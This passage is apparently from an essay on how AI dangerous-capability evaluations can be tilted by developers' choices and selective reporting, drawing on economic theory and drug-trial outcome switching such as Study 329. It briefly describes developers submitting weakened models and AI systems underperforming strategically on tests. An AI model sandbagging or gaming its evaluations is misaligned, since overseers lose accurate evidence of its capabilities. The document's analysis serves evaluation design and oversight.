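The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also used a single harness, so the flat results on medicine might partly reflect that harness. But an evaluator cannot assume that ten times the tokens will make a model look much more capable. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and its time horizon barely changed.

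A low token budget can be a sensible choice. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI says that the limit understates what models can do. The resulting figure is useful for comparing models, but a developer that quoted it as evidence of safety would be misusing it.

### The number of attempts

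GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A report could accurately give this as a 30 per cent success rate or state that the model can take over a company network. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the target may get only one attempt.

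Evaluators can also let a model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues examined this on five benchmarks, and it raised scores on all of them, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Telling the model whether each answer was right raised scores further on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 9 points without that feedback and 25 with it.

Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic for a novice who asks a model for laboratory advice and has no expert to check the answers. The study also gave a model credit for any correct answer, even one it later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

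How the evaluator divides the token budget can also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, replacing one long run with ten short runs of the same total length raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. But on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget this way. A report that gives only the total number of tokens doesn't show how they were divided.

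### The choice of tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. When METR dropped the public ones, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores were genuine. Either set of tasks was a reasonable choice, so a developer could have argued for the lower figure in good faith.

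METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, and says a different mix could often double or halve them. Changing the field has a far larger effect. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The mix also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

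Tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's cyber ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added an AI defender. AI attackers had succeeded between 41 and 100 per cent of the time on undefended networks. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended, they took none of the 15 machines in one scenario. In another, they took 45 per cent fewer machines and needed three times as long to break in.

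Few real networks use a leading AI model for defence, so those results may instead understate how well attacks would work in practice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in cyber tests, and AISI is adding defences to its own ranges.

### The people the model is compared with

A model's time horizon depends on the speed of the human testers as well as the model's skill. If METR's testers are slow, each task counts as longer and the model looks more capable. The testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so METR thinks its task times are probably too long.

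METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers, so its choice of testers makes tasks look longer. Some of its other choices make tasks look shorter. It leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and it averages times using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. The ordinary average would raise the times by about 25 per cent. Many of the longest tasks have only an estimated time, with no timed human attempt. METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

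Some definitions of the horizon are far more sensitive than METR's. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length beyond which humans do better than the model. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years, but the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes if properly motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did.

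### The threshold

The choice of success-rate threshold can reverse the verdict without changing the model's score. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only a little over one hour at 80 per cent. A rule that required extra safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours would apply to the model if it used the 50 per cent rate, but not if it used the 80 per cent rate.

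The right success rate for a threshold depends on the threat. A model probably needs to be very reliable to run for weeks unnoticed, but not to help a criminal who can retry cheaply. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts costs an attacker about $200 per success. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 per cent with 2 million tokens to 30 per cent with 50 million, and warns that such a rise could take it across a threshold.

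A protocol also has to specify whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval is compared with the limit. Under METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's central estimate was 11.3 hours, but the interval ran up to 40 hours. With a limit of 20 hours, the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the upper end. The upper end is the better choice when the test is meant to show that the model is unlikely to be over the limit.

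### When more elicitation is the wrong answer

Mistakes in most of these choices are more likely to understate what a model can do than to overstate it, and the usual remedy is to give the model more help. But OpenAI warns that an evaluator who allows too much budget when testing safeguards could overstate how likely or severe an attack is. Developers benefit from this argument, but it is sound, because attackers don't typically have 100 million tokens, instant feedback on every answer and an undefended target.

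How much a test should help the model succeed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Very favourable conditions suit a claim that rules out a danger, but if the model succeeds under them, the evaluator needs a more realistic test to find out how likely the danger is.

| Choice | Effect on the score | What to look for in a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | A later copy may score higher under the same name | The exact copy tested, and whether it is the one the developer released |
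| Safeguards | Refusals lower it; counting refusals as successes can raise it too far | Results with safeguards on and off, and the number of refusals |
| Harness | Ranges from almost no effect to 28 percentage points | Results from at least two harnesses, with the tokens each one used |
| Budget | Too small a budget lowers it, especially on long tasks | Scores at several budgets, and whether they were still rising |
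| Attempts | More tries and feedback on answers raise it | Success rate per try, number of tries, and any feedback given |
| Tasks | Can move it either way; undefended targets raise it | How many long tasks there were, which were public, and how realistic they were |
| Human comparison | Slower people make the model look more capable | Who the people were, and how many times are only estimates |
| Scoring | Counting cheats as successes raises it; counting them as failures lowers it | The number of cheating runs, and the result under each rule |
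| Threshold | None, but it can reverse the verdict | The success rate required, and whether the central estimate or the upper end counts |

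## How far can a developer shift the verdict without saying anything false?

Suppose that 30 per cent of new AI models are dangerous, and that a regulator allows a release only if the chance of danger after a pass is 10 per cent or less. The developer chooses the test, tells the regulator exactly how it works and reports every result truthfully. A perfect test would pass 70 per cent of models. By choosing a less accurate test, the developer can get about 78 per cent approved, even though the regulator knows exactly how the test works.

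This is a version of the model in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate, must report whatever the investigation finds, and faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor can get 60 per cent convicted, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

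### Choosing the test

Take 900 models, of which 270 are dangerous and 630 are safe. To get more than 630 approvals, the developer needs a test that lets some dangerous models through, but not so many that the regulator stops trusting a pass. If the test passes all 630 safe models and d dangerous ones, the share of passing models that are dangerous is d / (630 + d), and the regulator's limit is

d / (630 + d) ≤ 0.10

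Multiplying out gives d ≤ 63 + 0.1d, so 0.9d ≤ 63 and d ≤ 70. The test can therefore pass 70 of the 270 dangerous models, or about 26 per cent, and 700 of the 900 models overall, or about 78 per cent. No test can pass more, because at least nine in ten approved models must be safe and only 630 models are safe.

The other 200 models fail, and all of them are dangerous, so anyone who checked the failures would conclude that the test was very accurate.

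The regulator ends up no better off than if it had refused all 900. Its 10 per cent limit implies that one dangerous release does as much harm as nine safe releases do good, so the harm from the 70 dangerous releases exactly cancels the benefit of the 630 safe ones.

A developer could shift the verdict with an ordinary test by picking a token budget large enough to expose the most capable dangerous models but too small to expose the others. It might pick that budget simply because it is cheaper.

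The regulator can do much better by committing to a stricter limit than it wants. If it refuses any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of danger, the developer's best test passes about 636 models, of which only six are dangerous. But the regulator then has to stick to the rule and refuse a model with a 5 per cent chance of danger, even though that model would be worth releasing by its own standards.

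Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, that the regulator knows which test the developer chose and how often it errs, and that the developer reports the result. The outcome is the same even if the developer can withhold the result, as long as it cannot fake one and the regulator knows which test it ran. They give drug trials as one example of a setting that roughly fits, because companies have to register the design first.

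AI testing fits less well, partly because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous that could be used to measure how many a test misses. Suppose the regulator believes that the test misses 26 per cent of dangerous models, but it really misses half. Then 135 dangerous models pass, and about 18 per cent of the approved models are dangerous. So the 78 per cent figure is a ceiling only if the regulator knows how accurate the test is. A developer also usually knows more about its model than the regulator does before either chooses a test.

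### Choosing the result

Even with a fixed set of tasks, a developer can run the model in several settings and report only one result. Suppose the model's true success rate is 50 per cent in every setting, and each setting has 20 tasks. The average result is 10 successes, but luck typically moves a single result up or down by about 2.2 tasks (the standard deviation, √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5)), or 11 percentage points.

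If the developer tries five independent settings, the lowest score will average about 37 per cent. For any number k, the chance that all five settings have at least k successes is the fifth power of the chance that one does. Adding up these chances for every k from 1 to 20 gives the average lowest result, 7.4 successes out of 20.

The last column of the table supposes that a rule treats the model as dangerous if it scores above 40 per cent.

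| Settings tried | Tasks in each | Average lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is 40% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 37% | 77% |
| 20 | 20 | 29% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 200 | 46% | About 1% |

"The model solved 7 of 20 tasks" would be a true statement whenever that happened, but it leaves out the other settings. Using more tasks per setting helps a lot, because scores then vary less by chance and choosing which one to report makes less difference.

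Real settings aren't independent in this way. If the developer runs the same 20 tasks each time, the hard tasks stay hard, so scores vary less by chance. But the harness and budget can also affect the score, which lets the developer select for those effects as well as for luck.

A regulator that knows it is seeing the lowest of five scores can correct for the selection. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that selection can even help a decision-maker who anticipates it, depending on the shape of the noise. It helps when the noise is normal (bell-shaped), as it roughly is here. The lowest of five scores varies by about 7.5 points from one repetition to the next, compared with 11 for a single score, so a regulator that added 13 points back would get a better estimate than it would from a single honest run.

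That depends on people knowing that there were five settings and reacting correctly, which they may not do. In a laboratory experiment based on the same theory, *Persuasion Bias in Science* found that participants who played researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicted, but those who played evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although the theory predicted that it would sometimes hurt them.

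Reporting the highest score instead would not solve the problem, because the highest of five scores is 63 per cent on average. Holding back some tasks for a final run avoids both errors.

### Stopping after ten attempts

A developer can also run too few attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, it is tempting to conclude that it can't do the task. But if its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, and this stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 26 per cent:

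p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about one in four, at the 95 per cent confidence level (one-sided, since only the upper limit matters). Ten attempts is not unusually small, since AISI reported the same number for its cyber ranges.

To rule out a success rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator needs 59 attempts without a success. A model with that rate would fail n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, and 59 is the smallest n for which this is at most 0.05. Ruling out 10 per cent takes 29 such attempts, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299.

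A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An attacker who uses it 59 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who wants to rule out what a patient attacker could do therefore has to make about as many attempts as that attacker would.

At AISI's average of about $10 a run, 59 attempts at a single cyber task would cost roughly $590, which is affordable. That many attempts per task becomes a problem when there are a hundred tasks and three working days.

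These numbers are also the minimum, because they allow for luck but not for a weak harness.

### Who has to prove what

An ordinary drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug doesn't work, and the company needs enough data to overturn that assumption. A small trial usually hurts the company, because even an effective drug may produce results that are hard to distinguish from chance.

If a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from the assumption that the model is safe, a small test helps the developer. Suppose the limit is a 20 per cent success rate, the model's true rate is 30 per cent, and the evaluator makes ten attempts. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need at least five successes to show that the model is over the limit. The model would get fewer than five 85 per cent of the time, and the developer could then truthfully report that the test found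 no significant evidence of a success rate above the limit.

Reversing the burden means assuming that the model is at or over the limit until the evidence shows otherwise. A model with a 20 per cent success rate would fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. That is too often to rule out a 20 per cent rate, so even ten failures in ten attempts cannot clear the model. The developer needs at least 14 attempts, all of them failures, and so has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

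This is why a rule-out claim needs a different burden of proof from a drug trial's. In both cases, thin evidence should count against the party that wants approval. Copying the usual statistical test without changing its starting assumption makes thin evidence count in that party's favor.

Developers can reasonably object that a reversed burden will hold back safe models. With a limit of 5 per cent, a model whose true rate is only 1 per cent will get through 59 attempts without a success 55 per cent of the time. An evaluator can reduce this problem by planning 93 attempts and allowing one success. That plan clears the same model 76 per cent of the time and is no more likely to clear a model whose true rate is 5 per cent.

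But the evaluator has to choose between the two plans in advance. If it starts with 59 attempts and extends to 93 whenever it sees exactly one success, a model with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of being cleared, instead of the 5 per cent chance it would have under either plan alone.

Statistics also cannot establish that the tasks resemble the real threat or that nobody will find a better harness. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify such assumptions as part of any safety plan or regulatory effort. This burden seems to belong with the developer, who usually knows the most about the model.

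### Designing a test that a developer might tamper with

So far, the developer has tested the real model and told the truth about it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask what a regulator should do when the party being tested can secretly change what goes into the test. Their main example is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions during testing. An AI developer could similarly submit a weakened copy of its model.

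In the model, the regulator publishes a test, the developer decides how much to tamper, and the regulator approves or rejects based on the result. If tampering is free and undetectable, every test is useless, because every developer would tamper as much as it needed to win approval. The regulator would then have to decide based on what it believed before the test.

When tampering costs money, the regulator can set the pass mark above the standard it cares about. Suppose approval is worth $100 million, and each point of fake improvement in a model's safety score costs $10 million in engineering and expected fines. The regulator wants to approve every model whose true score is zero or more. If it sets the pass mark at zero, the developer of a model at minus 5 will spend $50 million on tampering and pass. With a pass mark of 10, the developer of any model below zero would have to spend more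 than $100 million to pass, so it wouldn't tamper.

A safe model at 4 would also fall short of this pass mark, so its developer spends $60 million on tampering to reach it. The test then passes all the safe models and none of the dangerous ones. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best tests depend on it. The remedy is odd because the developers of safe models bear the cost, and if they are too honest to tamper, the regulator will wrongly reject their models.

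Cheaper tampering makes things worse. Suppose each fake point costs $5 million and no model can score above 10, so the regulator cannot raise the pass mark any further. The developer of a model at minus 2 could then reach 10 for $60 million and make a $40 million profit. In theory, the regulator can solve this by giving that model a 40 per cent chance of passing without tampering, so that its developer gains nothing by tampering. A regulator might accept this for a car that slightly exceeds an emissions limit, but is unlikely to accept it for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

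A regulator that can detect tampering and commit to rejecting any model that shows signs of it gets the same result as it would with a perfect test. A regulator that cannot commit, and will approve whenever the evidence looks good enough, can still discourage tampering by using more than two grades.

Multiplying the numbers in the earlier example by eleven, to keep them whole, gives 6,930 safe models and 2,970 dangerous ones. Suppose the developer can make a dangerous model look exactly like a safe one at no cost. With a perfect pass-or-fail test, it would tamper with 770 of the dangerous models, or 26 per cent, because the regulator would still accept a pass. The outcome is the same as when the developer chose the test itself.

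Instead, the regulator uses a test that gives ten in eleven safe models a clear pass and the rest a borderline grade. The test fails nearly all dangerous models but gives 70 of them a borderline grade.

| | Clear pass | Borderline | What the regulator approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tampering | 6,300 safe | 630 safe, 70 dangerous | Both grades: 7,000 models, 70 of them dangerous |
| Tampering with 770 models | 6,300 safe, 700 dangerous | 630 safe, about 122 dangerous | Clear passes only: 7,000 models, 700 of them dangerous |

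Without tampering, exactly 10 per cent of the borderline models are dangerous, so the regulator approves them. Tampering raises that share to about 16 per cent, and the regulator, which can see how much the developer tampered, rejects them all. The developer gets 7,000 approvals either way, so it has no reason to tamper. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that with only two types of model, safe and dangerous, the best test of this kind gives the regulator at least half the benefit of a perfect test, even when tampering is free.

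They assume that the regulator can always tell whether a model has been tampered with. In AI testing, a weakened copy and a copy with an ordinary bug could look alike, so rejecting every suspicious model would also punish developers for honest mistakes.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Kasy and Spiess (2022) study selective reporting in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*. In their model, a company wants approval and can hide some of its results, but cannot lie about the ones it reports. The regulator does not know which results exist, so it cannot tell whether a missing result was unwelcome or the company never ran the experiment. In an example with ten possible results, a regulator that took the reported ones at face value would get a false positive almost half the time, when its test was supposed to allow 5 per cent.

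In their solution, the company chooses a test before seeing any data, and can pick any test that keeps false positives below the regulator's limit. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about anything the company has not reported. In an AI evaluation, a developer might register 100 runs and report 95, with four successes. The regulator would count the missing five as successes too, making nine. The developer therefore gains nothing by hiding a bad run and has a reason to report the good ones.

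The company has expertise that the regulator lacks, such as knowing which experiments are likely to work. It can use that knowledge to choose an informative test if it chooses before seeing the data, but afterwards it would choose a flattering one. In Kasy and Spiess's model, a regulator that hears from the company only after the results are in cannot use this expertise at all. This is a good argument for letting developers help write protocols, provided that they do so before anyone has seen a score.

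Letting the developer choose the test works for dangerous-capability evaluations only if the developer has to show that its model is below a capability limit. It will then choose the most sensitive test it can, as a drug company does when it has to show that its drug works. If the regulator instead presumes the model safe, a developer with a free choice will pick the test least likely to find a dangerous capability.

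A drug company would struggle to rehearse a trial in secret, because it needs patients and hospitals to run one. An AI developer can test its own model on its own computers and register the plan for that test the next day. The date on the plan therefore proves little unless some of the tasks or conditions are ones the developer could not have tried.

One answer is to keep the test tasks private. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that doesn't cover everything that matters, it cannot guarantee that developers will work on the rest. Drawing tasks at random from a private set encourages developers to cover more, but every round of testing reveals some of the set. In their model, if the evaluator never updates the set, the limit they prove on the resulting loss grows in proportion to m / (m + N), where m is the number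 of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Evaluators can counter this by continually adding new kinds of task.

However, Truong and colleagues assume that developers want high scores. Private tasks should also make it harder for a developer to rehearse a dangerous-capability evaluation or suppress one skill, but they would not stop it from submitting a model that is weaker at everything.

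Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, find that if a regulator tests repeatedly and can commit in advance, it should keep the test the same throughout. This holds even when the regulator is nearly certain of the answer, for example after a run of good results. They assume that what is being tested is either good or bad and never changes. AI developers keep changing their models, so a test the regulator had committed to could go out of date.

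All these theories also treat the model as a passive object that the developer submits. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations need to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Such a system might underperform on a test without its developer intending or knowing it. Fines and reputational damage give the developer a reason not to tamper with a test, but they may do nothing to prevent this kind of underperformance.

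## What happened when drug companies chose how their own trials were judged?

Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own medicines, and often design those trials too. Researchers have studied the results for decades, so there is far more evidence about what happens when drug companies help decide how their products are tested than when AI developers do.

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get which treatment. One group might take a new drug and another a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The groups should then be alike except for the treatment, so if one does much better, the treatment is probably the reason. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking what until the end. The sponsor is the company or public body responsible for the trial, and it normally pays for it.

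A trial of an antidepressant could measure mood, sleep or the number of patients who recover, after four weeks or after eight. The protocol names a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked, and usually several secondary ones. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than those named in the protocol. A sponsor that switches after seeing the results can pick whichever measure happened to come out well, much as a developer could run a model in five settings and report only the lowest score.

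### Study 329

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. It assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo.

The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, which measures depression from 0 to 52. Under the protocol, a drug had to beat the placebo by 4 points for the difference to be meaningful. The other outcome was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below.

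| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% |

Patients on paroxetine improved by 1.6 points more than those on placebo, well short of 4, and neither primary outcome was statistically significant. The 2001 journal article on the trial still called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

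Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial using the original protocol and the company's records. The original article had reported four outcomes as significant, and none of them appeared in any version of the protocol. According to the company's internal report, they came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence from the time that this plan existed, but never got any. If it did exist, the company chose the four outcomes before it could have known that they would look good, which would be much less serious than choosing them after seeing the results. But the article should still have told readers that the outcomes were late additions.

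The internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. Testing a drug that has no effect on 28 independent measures, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, gives a 76 per cent chance that at least one result will look significant (1 − 0.95²⁸). Measures of depression tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance was lower, but it still isn't surprising that some of the 28 favoured paroxetine.

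Le Noury and colleagues got figures for how well the drugs worked that matched those in the company's internal report, so nobody had to falsify the main results. They reached a different conclusion because they kept to the outcomes in the protocol.

The figures for side effects did differ. The company coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", and the article combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three groups. The article's figures implied that five patients on paroxetine and one on the placebo had shown suicidal or self-injuring behaviour. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and two on the placebo. They had to make some judgments, such as whether to include events that happened as patients were coming off the drug, and they checked the detailed records of only a third of the patients.

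The article, and later GSK, discounted the side effects because the differences from placebo were not statistically significant. If paroxetine made no difference, a gap at least as large as five against one would arise by chance about one time in five in groups of this size. For 11 against two, it would be about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues did not run significance tests on side effects, because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. A drug company looking for harms, like an AI developer looking for dangerous capabilities, benefits if the test finds nothing.

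*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 2002 that Study 329 was "a failed trial". The company's marketing had described the trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". Doctors in the United States wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, although the FDA had never approved the drug for them.

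In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned paroxetine. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial and had not released data from two other trials in which the drug failed. GSK told Le Noury and colleagues that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and that the company did not consider it false or misleading.

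The journal added a warning to the article only in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, ruling that the lawyer had no standing. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal had not retracted the article and was still reviewing it.

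### How often do published outcomes differ from the plan?

Few trials have led to a settlement like GSK's, but a mismatch between a trial's plan and its published report is common. Researchers compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 articles reporting them and found that 62 per cent of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. They also asked the people who ran the trials whether any outcomes had gone unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

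Sponsors often keep protocols private, so many later studies have used public registries, where researchers record a trial's main features. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one sample of articles from 2008, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 trials, or 31 per cent. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where its effect could be judged. These 147 were the better-documented trials, since fewer than half of the 323 trials in the sample had an adequate registry entry, according to NEJM Clinician.

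More recent figures are similar. According to Prieto and colleagues, a 2023 analysis that pooled 89 articles found changed primary outcomes in about a third of studies and changed secondary outcomes in between half and three-quarters. The problem may be worse in trials done in a hurry. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found that the registered and reported primary outcomes differed in 104 trials, or 49 per cent of those that could be compared. Only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed the change.

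Prieto and colleagues also describe a sample of 600 trials that gave a much lower estimate. Reviewers judged that only 5 per cent of the trials they could assess had a high risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome. But they could find a registry entry or protocol for only 123 of the 600. They also applied a stricter test, judging whether a discrepancy was likely to have biased the result rather than just whether there was one.

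Comparing the names of outcomes can miss some switches, because a researcher can keep the name and change the definition. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial's data using eight definitions of bleeding. The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77 per cent under one definition and by 6 per cent under another, and the smaller reduction could easily have been chance. There was no evidence that anyone had chosen the definition to get a better result, but a protocol that specified only "bleeding" as the outcome would have allowed any of the eight. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol similarly came from applying different definitions of success to the same runs.

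### What happened when researchers asked journals for corrections?

For six weeks in autumn 2015, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford checked every trial published in five leading medical journals (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if there was no such protocol, and searched the article for every planned outcome. Checking a trial took one to seven hours.

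The 67 trials had 915 planned outcomes. The articles left out 386 of these and added 365 others without labelling them as new. Fifty-eight of the trials had discrepancies, and the team wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
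| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published none of the letters. It had the best record on primary outcomes, but its articles correctly reported only 47 per cent of secondary outcomes. The *Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, and left the trials' authors to answer them.

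All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* denied ever requiring authors to comply. Its editors also said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although articles in the five journals had added an average of five unplanned ones each. They suggested that readers could check for discrepancies themselves, but few doctors have the several hours needed to check one article.

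The editors sometimes got the check wrong themselves. One hepatitis trial had planned to report whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. When Goldacre and colleagues pointed out that this result was missing, the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it was in a table, but the figure in that table came from the fourth week of treatment.

Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge two errors among 756 discrepancies. In both cases, they had missed a result because the article worded it differently. They also added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and disclosed this to readers.

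### When is a change justified?

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices, and that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change, and CONSORT allows it. Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, whatever the reason. Trial authors declared only about 14 per cent of the outcomes they added.

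Study 329 contains a good example of a justified change. The company had planned to recruit 100 patients for each group, but recruitment was slow and some of the trial's supplies were passing their expiry dates. The researchers looked at the scores of 189 patients without finding out which treatment each was taking. The scores varied less than expected, so a smaller trial could still detect a 4-point difference, and the company amended the protocol to reduce the target to 275 patients. Nobody making that decision knew which treatment was ahead, and the amendment was recorded, so Le Noury and colleagues could check it two decades later.

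Some discrepancies are just untidy record-keeping. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,238 completed trials with results posted on the US government's registry, and found that 95 per cent had changed their registered primary outcome at some point, mostly after the trial ended. Some of these edits may have corrected only spelling or wording, and the researchers suggest that people who post their results may be more diligent about updating their entries. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many sponsors chose outcomes to suit their results.

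Journals can also cause discrepancies. For *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) surveyed researchers who had reported recent trials, and 258 replied, or 29 per cent of those contacted. Only eight said an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome. One of them had planned two primary outcomes, and the journal asked for just one. Requests for extra analyses were much more common, at 36 per cent, and most authors agreed, often to avoid rejection. Reviewers also improved many articles, and when they asked for a different conclusion, it was nearly always a more cautious one.

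### Choosing favourable conditions in advance

A sponsor can report every planned outcome and still influence the result by choosing what its drug is compared with, at what dose, in which patients and for how long. Comparing the article with the protocol won't reveal this influence, because the protocol already contains those choices. Prieto and colleagues likewise point out that registering a trial cannot remove a bias already in its design.

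The comparison drug matters most, because a new drug looks more effective beside a rival given at too low a dose and easier to tolerate beside one given at too high a dose. In Study 329, patients on imipramine took an average of 206 milligrams a day, which Le Noury and colleagues consider high for adolescents. The average was 140 milligrams in six earlier adult trials that the company had submitted to the FDA. Paroxetine looked fairly easy to tolerate next to imipramine, but much less so next to the placebo. By Le Noury and colleagues' count, side effects led 15 per cent of the paroxetine group to drop out, compared with 33 per cent on imipramine and 7 per cent on the placebo.

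The choice of patients can hide harms as well. Study 329 excluded adolescents who had a definite plan for suicide or had attempted it during their current depression. There is an obvious ethical reason to exclude such patients from a trial that gives a third of participants a placebo. But the trial could then provide little evidence about how paroxetine would affect the patients at greatest risk, and doctors would presumably go on to prescribe it to some of them.

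A trial can also end too soon. Le Noury and colleagues looked separately at the period when patients were gradually stopping their medication. They found 47 side effects, 13 of them severe, among 19 patients coming off paroxetine, and 10 side effects, one of them severe, among nine patients coming off the placebo. These groups are small, but a trial that ended on the last day of full treatment would have missed these events.

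One choice in Study 329 may have worked against the company. All the patients had 45 minutes of supportive psychotherapy each week, mainly so that staff could assess them. The therapy may have helped the placebo group improve, which would have made it harder for either drug to show a benefit.

### Do sponsors get better results?

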